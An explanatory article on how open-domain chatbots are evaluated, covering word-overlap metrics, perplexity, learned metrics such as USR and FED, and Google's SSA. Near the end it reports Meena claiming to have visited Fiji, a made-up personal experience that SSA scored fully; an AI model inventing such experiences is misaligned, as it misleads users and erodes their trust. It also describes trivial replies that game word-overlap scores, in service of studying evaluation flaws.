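# Measuring what users think of open-domain chatbots: overall scores, single ratings and multi-scale evaluation

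## What it means to evaluate an open-domain chatbot

An open-domain chatbot is a program that converses with people on any topic and has no fixed task. A task-oriented dialogue system does a particular job through conversation, such as booking a ticket, finding a restaurant or playing a song in a car. Evaluating either kind means judging from its conversations how well it does, usually with a number, so that developers can see whether a change helped and other people can compare systems. Researchers had a workable way to evaluate task-oriented systems by the late 1990s, but they still disagree about what to measure in open-domain chatbots.

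### Task-oriented and open-domain dialogue

When a dialogue system has a task, the evaluator can check whether the system completed it. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on evaluation methods for dialogue systems*, describe the user's goal as a set of constraints and a set of requests. For example, a user might need a bar in the city centre that serves beer (the constraints) and want its name, address and phone number (the requests). The evaluator checks whether the system found such a bar and gave all three details, and uses the results to calculate a task-success rate. The evaluator also measures how many turns or minutes the conversation took, with fewer being better.

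Even for systems built to do a task, measures of success and cost don't fully explain user satisfaction. PARADISE, a framework that Walker and colleagues published in 1997, uses these measures to predict users' answers to a satisfaction questionnaire. On three spoken systems, for email, voice dialling and train timetables, it accounted for about half of the variation in satisfaction. Some of the rest is noise, and some presumably reflects how the conversation felt.

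A chat has no constraints to satisfy. *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (Huang, Zhu and Gao, 2020) contrasts what a developer would try to maximise in task-oriented and open-domain bots. A ticket-booking bot should collect the details it needs in as few turns as possible. An open-domain bot should keep the user engaged over the long term, which it can do in many ways, from telling jokes to comforting somebody after a bad day. Conversation length is also harder to interpret in a chat. Taking forty turns to book one train ticket is a failure, but a forty-turn chat may mean that the user enjoyed it or that they kept trying to get a sensible answer.

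Open-domain chat also has no single correct reply to compare against. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "what do you think of Michael Jackson?" One good reply praises his dancing, another brings up the allegations against him, and a third asks which album the user likes best. Hundreds of other replies would be just as good, and they would have few words in common. A program that scores replies by their resemblance to one stored answer will mark most of them wrong. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem, and it is the main reason that methods from machine translation, where good answers are more alike, work poorly for chat.

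### The chatbots that researchers tested

Five open-domain chatbots appear repeatedly in studies of evaluation methods. Mitsuku, now called Kuki, is a hand-built character that has been in development since 2005 and has won the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots, five times. Cleverbot, which Rollo Carpenter put online in 2008, searches its past conversations for something like the user's message and answers with what a person once replied. DialoGPT is a Microsoft neural network that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. Google's Meena has 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Facebook's BlenderBot followed a few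 months later with up to 9.4 billion parameters, and Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, trained it further on conversations that blend personality, knowledge and empathy.

Despite the name, it is not clear that open-domain chatbots have been tested on open-domain conversation. Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, took 50 of the conversations that Google had released from its tests of Meena and sorted them using a list of 39 kinds of everyday talk, such as gossip, complaining or making plans. Both annotators labelled 44 of the 50 as small talk. Of 50 conversations between two people from the same release, 49 were also small talk. The cause was therefore the instruction, which had strangers chat about nothing in particular, and not the chatbot.

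They then ran a pilot in which one tester led BlenderBot, and afterwards a human stranger, through 16 kinds of conversation. Five judges compared each pair of transcripts and favoured the human in nearly every kind. In Facebook's own evaluation, by contrast, judges had preferred BlenderBot to human chats 49% of the time, which is practically a tie. Small talk may not explain the gap, because BlenderBot lost at small talk in the pilot too. The tester was told to continue with the situation even when the replies stopped making sense, which is hard on a weak chatbot, and a pilot with one tester is too small to support firm conclusions. It is safer to conclude, as Roller and colleagues did about their own results, that human judgments depend heavily on the set-up, including the topic, the length of the chat and who does the chatting.

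### The choices in any evaluation

Setting up an evaluation means making several decisions, and each one affects what the result can show.

A program or a person can evaluate a chatbot. An automatic metric is a score that a program computes without anyone judging the conversation. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that such metrics were cheaper, faster and more consistent than people, but far less accurate, because the programs understood little of the conversation. People understand it, but different people give the same reply different ratings, and one person's ratings can shift with their mood.

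Evaluators can also choose between rating single replies (turn-level rating) and whole conversations (dialogue-level rating). An inexpensive way to get turn-level ratings is to have each chatbot continue a fixed snippet of conversation and ask a rater to judge the reply. Adiwardana and colleagues at Google compiled 1,477 such snippets. The comparison is fair because every chatbot responds to the same prompts. But a rater who sees only one reply can't tell whether a chatbot repeats itself, forgets what the user told it or contradicts what it said ten minutes earlier. These problems can show up in live conversation, so the Google team also had people chat with each system for 14 to 28 turns. The team still labelled the replies one at a time, however, and Doğruöz and Skantze object that such labels miss whether the conversation is coherent as a whole.

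Ratings may be absolute or comparative. On a Likert item, the rater answers a statement or question on an ordered scale, such as 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two systems. Raters use scales differently, so one person's 3 can mean the same as another's 5. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) adjusted for this by re-expressing each rater's scores relative to that rater's own average and spread. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem but don't measure how good either system is. When judges found BlenderBot more engaging than Meena by 75% to 25%, the result didn't show whether either was engaging.

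Evaluations also differ in who does the rating. An interlocutor rates a conversation they took part in, while a third-party rater only reads it. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) shows that their ratings can differ widely. It used 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's university competition for social chatbots, which users had rated from 1 to 5 after chatting. One of the two researchers, an expert in dialogue systems, then read and rated the same conversations. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.13, on a coefficient where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Collapsing the scale to "low" and "high" raised it only to 0.22. The expert was also harsher, giving top marks to 3 conversations, while users gave them to 20.

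One reader is not enough to show whether the gap comes from reading a conversation rather than taking part in it, or from that particular reader. Deriu and colleagues report a study in which user and expert ratings correlated at 0.66. This differs from Finch and Choi's low figure partly because the two used different measures. An expert who is uniformly harsher than users does not lower a correlation, but does lower the coefficient that Finch and Choi used. Still, the low figure fits common sense, since a reader has to guess at the boredom or pleasure that the user felt.

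Finally, the rater can answer one question or many. An overall rating is one number or one vote for the whole conversation, while multi-scale evaluation rates the same conversation on several separate scales, such as attentiveness, trust and consistency. Mehri and colleagues point out that every added question costs money and tires the rater, which creates constant pressure to ask fewer. But a single rating doesn't show what the user disliked. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,000 cases from conversations in which users of a large Chinese AI assistant had clicked "dislike". The developers had received the same click in every case, but the problem was a long-winded reply, a misread intention or an unfinished task in 64% of cases and a factual error in only 7%.

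### What researchers did in practice

Finch and Choi also reviewed 20 papers on open-domain dialogue published since 2018, mostly at leading venues. Seventeen used automatic metrics, and sixteen had people rate replies to fixed snippets of dialogue. Only two had people talk to the chatbot and then judge it themselves, although the field aims to build chatbots that people enjoy talking to. No paper used all three approaches.

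The rating scales were even less standardized. Finch and Choi found 21 names for the qualities that papers asked people to rate, 11 of which appeared in only one paper each. Many overlapped, and Finch and Choi were able to reduce the list to eight. The same name could also mean different things. "Consistency" usually means that a chatbot does not contradict itself, but in one paper it meant that the reply was fluent and grammatical. Nine papers rated fluency, the most common quality, on four different scales (0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10). Their instructions ranged from judging whether the rater could understand the reply to judging whether its grammar was correct. Fluency scores from different papers therefore cannot be compared, even after rescaling.

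### Reliability, validity, sensitivity and agreement

Researchers use many evaluation procedures and rely on four ideas to tell the good ones from the bad.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. To test it, Ji and colleagues had crowd workers chat with ten chatbots and rate each conversation on seven statements, then ran the whole study again. The chatbots' scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

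Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Schoolchildren's shoe size can be measured very reliably, and it correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it is a poor reading test. Automatic metrics make it easy to mistake reliability for validity, since a program that counts matching words gives the same text the same score every time, whether or not the score reflects the quality of the conversation.

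An evaluation method's sensitivity is its ability to detect a real difference between chatbots with a given amount of data. A less sensitive method needs more conversations and ratings to detect the same difference, and these cost money. A study that uses an insensitive method may therefore find "no difference" between two systems only because the researchers could not afford enough data.

Agreement, or inter-annotator agreement, is how far different raters give the same judgment of the same material, beyond chance. If two teachers each passed nine essays in ten at random, they would still match on about eight in ten, so a raw match of 80% would not show that they judge essays alike. Adiwardana and colleagues reported that their raters of the chatbot Meena matched 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense, but that agreement was only 0.42 on a coefficient that corrects for chance.

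Average ratings can be reliable even when agreement on single conversations is low. Ji and colleagues argue that random disagreement cancels out when ratings are averaged over hundreds of conversations, and their repeated study supports this. These averages are good enough for ranking chatbots, but they don't show how one conversation felt to one person.

### How well the older studies have aged

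Most studies comparing evaluation methods date from 2016 to 2023 and tested systems far weaker than the chatbots of 2026. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, show that the gap was already wide in 2024. In one conversation about helping clients online, a speaker asks what kind of service the other provides. Mitsuku, an older chatbot, had replied, "Is there only one?" Given the same context, Claude 3 and Llama 3 each described a plausible service. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated Mitsuku's reply 2 out of 5 for relevance and the newer models' replies 5.

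Since then, chatbots have become able to pass for people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at once, then said which was which. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. In a Finnish version, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which is chance level.

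Researchers testing the latest chatbots still have to decide how to word a rating statement, whether to ask the person who chatted or a reader, and how to check that a result repeats, just as they did with Meena. The methods for doing this have lasted better than the scores, which are out of date, as are some of the scales. Mendonça and colleagues gave 100 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written to three annotators, who found no fluency problems in any of them. A fluency scale that once separated good systems from bad no longer does so, because all of them now get full marks. Nobody has shown that this has happened to scales for trust or attentiveness.

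The remaining question for each measure, old or new, is which of a user's impressions of a conversation it captures.

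## Automatic scores: word overlap, perplexity and learned metrics

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers tend to collect them only for the finished chatbot and use automatic metrics until then. Ji and colleagues point out that two dialogue competitions, ConvAI2 and the sixth Dialog System Technology Challenge, ranked entries by automatic scores and had people judge only the top ones. If those scores were wrong, the judges may never have seen the chatbot they would have liked most.

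Researchers have mainly used three kinds of metric. Word-overlap metrics compare a chatbot's reply with one that a person wrote. Perplexity measures how well the chatbot's underlying model predicts what people write. Learned metrics use a second neural network to score the conversation.

### Word overlap

The best-known word-overlap metric is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues designed for machine translation in 2002. To use it on a chatbot, the evaluator cuts off a real conversation and has the chatbot reply. A program then compares the chatbot's reply with the person's actual reply, called the reference.

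The program counts n-grams, which are runs of n words in a row. The n-gram precision, pₙ, is the share of the n-grams in the chatbot's reply that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it, so a chatbot can't score well by repeating one common word. BLEU-N combines the precisions for runs of one word up to N words:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

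BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the reply is at least as long as the reference and shrinks towards 0 as the reply gets shorter. Without it, a one-word reply could have perfect precision. Most researchers use N = 4.

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which one friend suggests a movie for the evening. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The chatbot replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This is a good answer, but none of its nine words occurs in the reference, so p₁ is 0/9 and BLEU is 0.

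Suppose another chatbot had replied, "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active." This makes little sense, because the speaker turns down a film while claiming to love films. But eight of the reply's nine words are in the reference, and so are six of its eight word pairs. The two are the same length, so BP is 1, and BLEU-2 is (8/9 × 6/8)^(1/2), or about 0.82.

Two other metrics match words less strictly. ROUGE-L, which comes from research on automatic summaries, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. Neither change helps much when two good answers are about different things, as with the film reply.

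Liu and colleagues compared the metrics with human judgments on Twitter conversations, which were mostly casual, and on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversations from each set and collected five replies to each conversation: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, one from each of three models, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest.

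The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the human ratings. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.358 | 0.038 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.342 | 0.122 |
| METEOR | 0.189 | 0.063 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.124 | 0.054 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.948 | 0.955 |

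On Ubuntu, no metric had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. On Twitter, BLEU had a weak one, partly because of shared punctuation and very common words. When the researchers removed these, BLEU-2's correlation fell from 0.358 to 0.203. Only four replies shared a four-word sequence with the reference, so BLEU-4's correlation came from a small constant that the software adds to avoid zeros, which made BLEU-4 a noisy version of BLEU-2.

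Twenty conversations per set is a small sample, and Liu and colleagues accept that BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 might do better on a larger one. But the volunteers agreed closely when rating the same replies, so noisy ratings can't explain the result.

The researchers also tested metrics that compare meanings instead of exact words. These use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They did no better, and one example shows why. A Twitter user writes that they have never felt sadder and asks whether the other person really wants to hear the story. The reference reply is a kind offer to listen. A model replied "i know, i 'm just so happy for you", followed by a row of exclamation marks. The embedding metrics gave this reply a high score, probably because "happy" lies close to "welcome" in the reference, but the volunteers gave it a low one.

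Word-overlap scores are also easy to game. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) tested a chatbot that gave the same reply to everything: the ten most common tokens in a data set, including full stops, commas and words such as "the" and "of". On F-1, a word-overlap score that balances precision with coverage of the reference, this reply scored 3.6 points higher than a trained neural network.

### Adding more reference replies

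One reference can't represent every good reply, so an obvious remedy is to collect more. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) did this for DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*. They cut 1,000 test conversations at every turn, which gave 6,740 starting points, and paid crowd workers to write four more replies to each. The program then scores the chatbot's reply against each of the five references and keeps the highest score.

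In one example, a diner asks for the check and a model answers that it will grab it and be right back. Human raters gave this reply 5 out of 5, but its BLEU-2 score was 0.03 because the original reference was a question about how everything was. With new references, including "i 'll be right back with it", the score rose to 0.33.

Extra references also brought automatic scores closer to human ratings across the data. Crowd workers rated 500 replies, five to each of 100 conversations. When the researchers used all five references instead of one, BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with these ratings rose from 0.025 to 0.208, and METEOR's rose from 0.106 to 0.225. With one reference, replies written by people implausibly got a lower BLEU-2 score than those of three of the four models, but with several references they scored much higher than the models' replies.

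Still, no metric's correlation reached 0.3, so the best accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. Collecting even more references probably wouldn't help much, because the correlations rose steeply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. Extra references also raise the scores of dull replies, since a bland sentence has more chances to match one of them. Gupta and colleagues suggest collecting more references for open questions such as "What did you do yesterday?" than for "Would you like to dance?", which has fewer possible answers.

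### Perplexity

Most modern chatbots are built on a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity measures how high a probability the model gives to the words that people really wrote. For a text of N words to which the model gave the probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is:

Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose a person replied "I love the sea", and the model gave these four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, so perplexity is (1/0.0025)^(1/4), or about 4.5. This is the same perplexity as choosing between about 4.5 equally likely words each time. If the model had given "sea" a probability of only 0.0025, perplexity would have been about 14. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1, when the model gives every word a probability of 1.

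Perplexity avoids the problem of the film reply because a model can give high probabilities to many different good answers. It also takes no extra work, since developers already train the model to reduce it. But it can't be calculated for hand-written chatbots such as Mitsuku, or for those such as Cleverbot that look up old replies, because they don't produce the necessary probabilities. Scores also aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into different units.

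The strongest evidence for any automatic metric comes from Google's work on Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of the model, varying the number of layers, the length of training and the network design. They plotted each version's perplexity against its SSA, the average of the share of replies that make sense and the share that are specific to the conversation. In live chats, a linear fit had an R-squared of 0.93, meaning that perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA between versions. With fixed snippets of conversation, the R-squared was 0.94. The results surprised the team because earlier work, such as Liu's, had found only weak links between automatic metrics and human judgment.

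Every point on the line is a version of Meena, and all the versions were trained on the same data and used the same method to turn probabilities into replies. The result therefore shows that perplexity can rank versions of one model, but not that it can rank chatbots from different makers. The team also said it was unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities.

The other objection is that perplexity depends only on a chatbot's probabilities, so it doesn't change with the decoding method, which is how the chatbot turns those probabilities into a reply. Asked why it liked the ocean, Meena gave answers such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." when it searched for the most probable reply, and answers about snorkelling and open water when it drew 20 random replies and kept the most probable one. Its perplexity was 10.2 in both cases.

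Human ratings changed a good deal with the decoding method. Drawing 20 candidate replies instead of one raised Meena's SSA by about 10 points. Limiting each draw to the 40 likeliest word pieces and slightly adjusting the randomness raised it from 72% to 74%, and a rule that blocked repeated replies then raised it to 79%. The gain from 72% to 79% is half of the distance to the 86% that people scored, but perplexity did not change.

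Users notice when a chatbot repeats itself. The basic version repeated replies towards the end of about a third of its live conversations. In one of them, the user asked, "are you lying to me?", and the chatbot answered this and the next three messages by saying that it would love to go to Japan. A developer who looked only at perplexity would not have known that some users were losing trust in the chatbot.

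The same thing happened with a smaller model. Mehri and Eskenazi ran one trained network with four decoding methods, and human raters gave its replies average scores between 2.29 and 2.76 out of 5. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that perplexity doesn't evaluate the replies a chatbot produces, and that earlier work had not always found a link between perplexity and human judgment. Perplexity is a sensible guide for a developer comparing versions of one model with one decoding method, but it isn't a safe substitute for ratings outside that setting.

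### Learned metrics: USR and FED

Learned metrics need no reference reply and compute their scores from probabilities. Language-model judges are a later, related method in which researchers instead prompt a large model to rate a conversation.

USR takes in three things: the conversation so far, one reply, and a fact that the reply should draw on. In one data set the fact is a piece of general knowledge, and in another it is a description of the speaker's personality. USR puts these through RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words, and computes two kinds of score:

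- It hides each word of the reply in turn and checks how well RoBERTa predicts it. Garbled or unnatural replies score badly.
- It estimates the probability that the reply really belongs to this conversation, or to this fact, and wasn't picked at random from another one. The score should fall for replies that are off topic, and for generic ones such as "I don't know", which would fit almost anywhere.

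These scores stand for whether the reply is understandable, natural, in keeping with the conversation, interesting and based on the fact. A formula combines them into one overall score. Mehri and Eskenazi describe USR as unsupervised, meaning that it learns without human ratings. This is true of the separate scores, but Mehri and Eskenazi used human ratings to set the weights in the formula.

USR did better than word overlap on the data its creators tested. Its Spearman correlation with people's overall ratings of single replies was 0.42 on the general-knowledge conversations and 0.47 on the personality ones. METEOR, the best word-overlap metric, reached 0.34 and 0.25. USR's creators also report a correlation of 1.0 when ranking whole systems, but this is weak evidence because there were only four or five sources of replies to rank, and one of them was a person.

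*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) bases the FED metric on the idea that a user's next message often shows what they thought of the chatbot's last reply. FED uses Microsoft's DialoGPT to calculate how likely certain next messages would be after a given conversation. To score how interesting a reply is, it compares messages such as "Wow! Very interesting." with messages such as "That's really boring." It adds up the log-probabilities of the positive messages and subtracts those of the negative ones. If DialoGPT gives the positive message a log-probability of −20 and the negative one −23, the score is +3.

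FED does this for 18 qualities, eight for single replies and ten for whole conversations, and averages them to get overall scores. It was tested on 124 conversations in which a person talked to Meena, Mitsuku or another person. Five crowd workers had rated each conversation on the same qualities. The highest correlation any version of FED reached with the overall ratings was 0.443 for whole conversations and only 0.209 for single replies.

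The same version's correlation varied widely between qualities, at 0.476 for depth of topic, 0.306 for whether the chatbot seemed to understand the user, 0.262 for likeability and 0.116 for consistency. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute this to DialoGPT's training on Reddit. Forum users often say that something is boring but rarely reply that a stranger has contradicted an earlier comment, so the model had little chance to learn when such a reply would fit. The human ratings of consistency were also noisier than most others, which would lower any correlation, though probably not as far as 0.116.

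### Testing the metrics on live conversations

Ji and colleagues provide a harder test, because the people who held and rated the conversations had no part in developing the metrics. They compared several metrics with their crowd workers' ratings of ten chatbots, using the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. Each point was one chatbot's average.

The word-overlap scores all correlated negatively with the overall ratings, at −0.883 for BLEU-4, −0.799 for ROUGE-L and −0.321 for METEOR. Ranking the chatbots by BLEU-4 would have put them in almost the reverse order. The researchers computed these scores on a standard set of test conversations rather than on the live chats, so some mismatch was likely. The type of chatbot may also matter. The best-liked chatbots choose from a stock of human-written sentences, while the least popular ones compose replies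 word by word. Composed replies tend to use common phrases, which are more likely to overlap with a reference.

They computed USR and FED on the live conversations themselves, using the medium-sized DialoGPT for FED. The table shows the correlations for each rating scale. They reversed the ratings for "repetitive" and "robotic", so a positive correlation always means that better chatbots tended to score higher on the metric.

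| What people rated | FED | USR |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.590 | −0.230 |
| Not repetitive | 0.841 | −0.713 |
| Not robotic | 0.528 | −0.070 |
| Consistent | 0.236 | 0.214 |
| Stays on topic | 0.046 | 0.222 |
| Interesting | 0.028 | −0.451 |
| Fluent | −0.138 | −0.227 |
| Fun | −0.339 | −0.378 |

FED was good at picking out repetitive chatbots, but its results for fun and interest were poor. USR gave higher scores to repetitive chatbots, probably because part of it checks whether a reply belongs to the conversation, and a repetitive chatbot's replies closely resemble the conversation so far.

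These correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only ten chatbots. With ten points, a correlation must be above about 0.63 or below −0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For FED's overall figure of 0.590, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.89. The chatbots were also not fully independent, because they were five designs, each with and without an invented personality. When the researchers used a larger DialoGPT to compute FED, the correlation for fun changed from −0.339 to 0.115. BLEU-4's negative correlation and FED's 0.841 for repetition are large enough to be credible despite the small sample, but most of the others could easily have had the opposite sign with ten different chatbots.

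### Why an overall score can miss a particular impression

A metric that predicts overall ratings well may still fail to predict a particular impression, because an overall rating combines several impressions and a metric can predict it by capturing only one or two of them.

Simple arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. Let a be the correlation between a metric and the overall rating, and b the correlation between the overall rating and some particular scale, such as trust. The correlation between the metric and trust can then lie anywhere in this range:

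a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

If a is FED's 0.590 and b is 0.6, the metric's correlation with trust could be anything from about −0.29 to almost 1. A much better metric narrows this range but leaves some uncertainty. Meena's R-squared of 0.93 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96, but if b were 0.5, the metric's correlation with the particular scale could still be as low as 0.25.

On the personality conversations, USR's overall score had a correlation of 0.47 with people's overall ratings of the replies, but only 0.02 with their ratings of how interesting the replies were. The score mostly reflected whether a reply fitted the conversation, with a correlation of 0.53. Ignoring the speaker's described personality was one of the most common faults in these replies, so a metric that detected this fault could do well overall without measuring how interesting the replies were.

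People also weigh qualities differently when they give an overall score. Mehri and Eskenazi measured how much each rater's overall scores depended on each quality, and found that one rater cared most about naturalness while another gave more weight to the use of facts. An average of the overall scores doesn't show this difference, and neither does a metric that predicts the average.

Automatic metrics have hardly been tested against some user impressions. The closest measures of attentiveness and liking are FED's scores for understanding and likeability, which correlate with human ratings at 0.306 and 0.262, well below the 0.443 for its overall score. None of these studies asked people whether they trusted the chatbot, so they don't show how BLEU, perplexity, USR or FED relate to trust.

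## SSA and ACUTE-Eval, the two standard human measures

Researchers test automatic metrics by comparing them with human judgments, so which metrics look good depends on the human measure used. Around 2020, two human measures became standard for open-domain chatbots. In Google's Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA), people label a chatbot's replies one at a time. In Facebook's ACUTE-Eval, they read two whole conversations and pick the better speaker.

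### How SSA works

Adiwardana and colleagues designed SSA to compare Meena with other chatbots. A rater reads a conversation up to the chatbot's latest reply, then answers one or two yes-or-no questions about that reply.

The rater first judges whether the reply makes sense in context. A reply fails if anything about it seems off, whether it is confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If it makes sense, the rater then judges whether it is specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" is not a specific answer to "I love tennis", because it would fit dozens of other remarks, but an answer that mentions Roger Federer is specific.

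A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific. SSA is the mean of the two percentages:

SSA = (% of replies that make sense + % of replies that are specific) / 2

SSA includes specificity because a chatbot can make sense just by giving safe, generic replies. To show this, the Google team built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found that 70% of its replies made sense, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a far better chatbot. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA is (70 + 0)/2 = 35. DialoGPT's replies were specific 39% of the time, so its SSA is (62 + 39)/2, or about 51, which correctly ranks it above GenericBot.

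The team used SSA in two set-ups. In the static one, every chatbot replies to the same 1,477 conversation snippets, each one to three turns long, and five crowd workers label each reply. Some snippets test consistency. In one, a speaker says they like movies, mostly sci-fi, and the other person asks which is their favourite. The chatbot answers as the first speaker, and its reply fails if it says it doesn't like movies, because that contradicts what the speaker already said.

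In the interactive set-up, people chat with a chatbot about anything they like for 14 to 28 turns. Each model had 100 of these conversations, which gave at least 700 labelled replies per model. The person chatting usually labelled the replies too. For Mitsuku, and for conversations between two people, volunteers at Google chatted and five crowd workers labelled each turn afterwards.

Meena's SSA in live chats was 79, and people scored 86. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap, because interactive SSA had a standard deviation of only 1 point across seven evaluations of one version of Meena. About 97% of people's turns made sense but only 75% were specific, since people also give generic replies such as "sounds good" when they have nothing to add.

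### Why only two questions

After several rounds of pilot studies, Adiwardana and colleagues settled on two questions that crowd workers found easy to understand. Extra questions added no further information, and more subjective ones lowered agreement between raters. Raters also agreed less on specificity, the more subjective of the two judgments, when they labeled Meena's replies. They matched on 66% of replies for specificity and 76% for sensibleness. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.30 for specificity and 0.42 for sensibleness.

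To check SSA, the team also had crowd workers judge, in a separate run, whether each reply looked like something a person might say. A straight-line fit of each chatbot's share of "human-like" replies against its SSA, with people included as one more point, had an R-squared of 0.96.

This is good evidence that SSA tracks what raters call human-like, but it doesn't show that both questions are needed. Sensibleness alone fitted the human-like labels even better, with an R-squared of 0.99, and specificity alone fitted them worse, at 0.89. The specificity question is still useful because it penalises dull replies, which raters may accept as perfectly human. The fit also compares averages for whole chatbots, and many different measures would correlate across a set that ranges from weak chatbots to real people.

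The reasons for stopping at two questions suit a developer who wants to rank chatbots cheaply, but they are weaker for anyone who wants to know how a conversation felt. The pilot studies took place before the team had tested any of the chatbots, so they couldn't show whether another question would separate two chatbots with the same SSA. Dropping questions on which raters disagree also tends to remove questions about feelings, because two people can honestly differ on whether a chatbot seemed attentive. A question with low agreement on single replies can still be useful, since Ji and colleagues found that averages over many conversations can be reliable.

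### Mitsuku and Cleverbot tie at 56

Two very different chatbots can have the same SSA. Suppose one always makes sense but is never specific, while another talks nonsense half the time and is both sensible and specific the other half. Their scores are (100 + 0)/2 and (50 + 50)/2, so both get 50, although users would probably call the first dull and the second confused.

Mitsuku and Cleverbot, a real but less extreme example, both scored 56 in live chats. Mitsuku made sense more often (72% against 68%), while Cleverbot was specific more often (45% against 40%). Only a reply that makes sense can be specific, so these percentages give the share of each chatbot's replies that don't make sense, that make sense but aren't specific, and that are both sensible and specific. The table gives this breakdown for all the live conversations with published percentages. XiaoIce is Microsoft's Mandarin-speaking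 companion chatbot.

| Speaker | Makes no sense | Makes sense but generic | Makes sense and specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3% | 22% | 75% | 86 |
| Mitsuku | 28% | 32% | 40% | 56 |
| Cleverbot | 32% | 23% | 45% | 56 |
| DialoGPT | 43% | 18% | 39% | 48 |
| XiaoIce | 55% | 28% | 17% | 31 |

SSA gives a reply no credit if it is nonsense, half credit if it is sensible but generic, and full credit if it is sensible and specific. The tie between Mitsuku and Cleverbot depends on this equal weighting of sensibleness and specificity. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, a paper on a later Google chatbot, gave sensibleness three times the weight of specificity when their system chose between possible replies. Those weights would put Mitsuku ahead by 64 to 62, and reversing them would put Cleverbot ahead by 51 to 48.

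The tie also depends on the set-up. Cleverbot scored 56 in live chats but only 44 on the fixed snippets, where its specificity fell from 45% to 28%. Adiwardana and colleagues suspected that Cleverbot could steer live chats towards topics it handled well, and that greetings and goodbyes, which it also handled well, made up a good part of a 14-turn conversation. Crowd workers chatted with Cleverbot while Google volunteers chatted with Mitsuku, and this mismatch could matter because the differences between the two chatbots are only four and five points.

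### What neither question asks

XiaoIce has the lowest SSA in the table, yet the volunteers who chatted with it reported that it showed empathy and personality. Its replies were often generic and sometimes unrelated to the conversation, but they came across as fun. The test also put XiaoIce at a disadvantage, because the volunteers could not reset it between conversations, most of them shared one account, and its makers said that the public version was limited. The remarks about empathy are only impressions, but SSA gives no credit for warmth, so XiaoIce would have scored 31 whether or not it was good company. Adiwardana and colleagues name SSA's omission of empathy as a limitation and suggest adding it, along with humour and deep reasoning.

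SSA also doesn't measure trust, and it can even reward replies that might damage it. In one static example, a speaker named Fiji as their favourite island, and Meena replied that it had been there once and that it was the most beautiful place it had ever been. The reply got full marks for sensibleness and specificity. A person might say the same, but a chatbot has never been to Fiji, and a user who thought about this might wonder what else it was making up.

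Neither question covers interest in the user. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), researchers rated health conversations between users and language models. In one, the model listed potentially alarming diagnoses without addressing how the user might feel about them. It also first called the symptoms "likely to be short-lived" and later "a cause for concern" without explaining the change, which the researchers thought may have weakened the user's trust. A strict SSA rater might mark the later reply as a contradiction, but the list of diagnoses could still be both sensible and specific.

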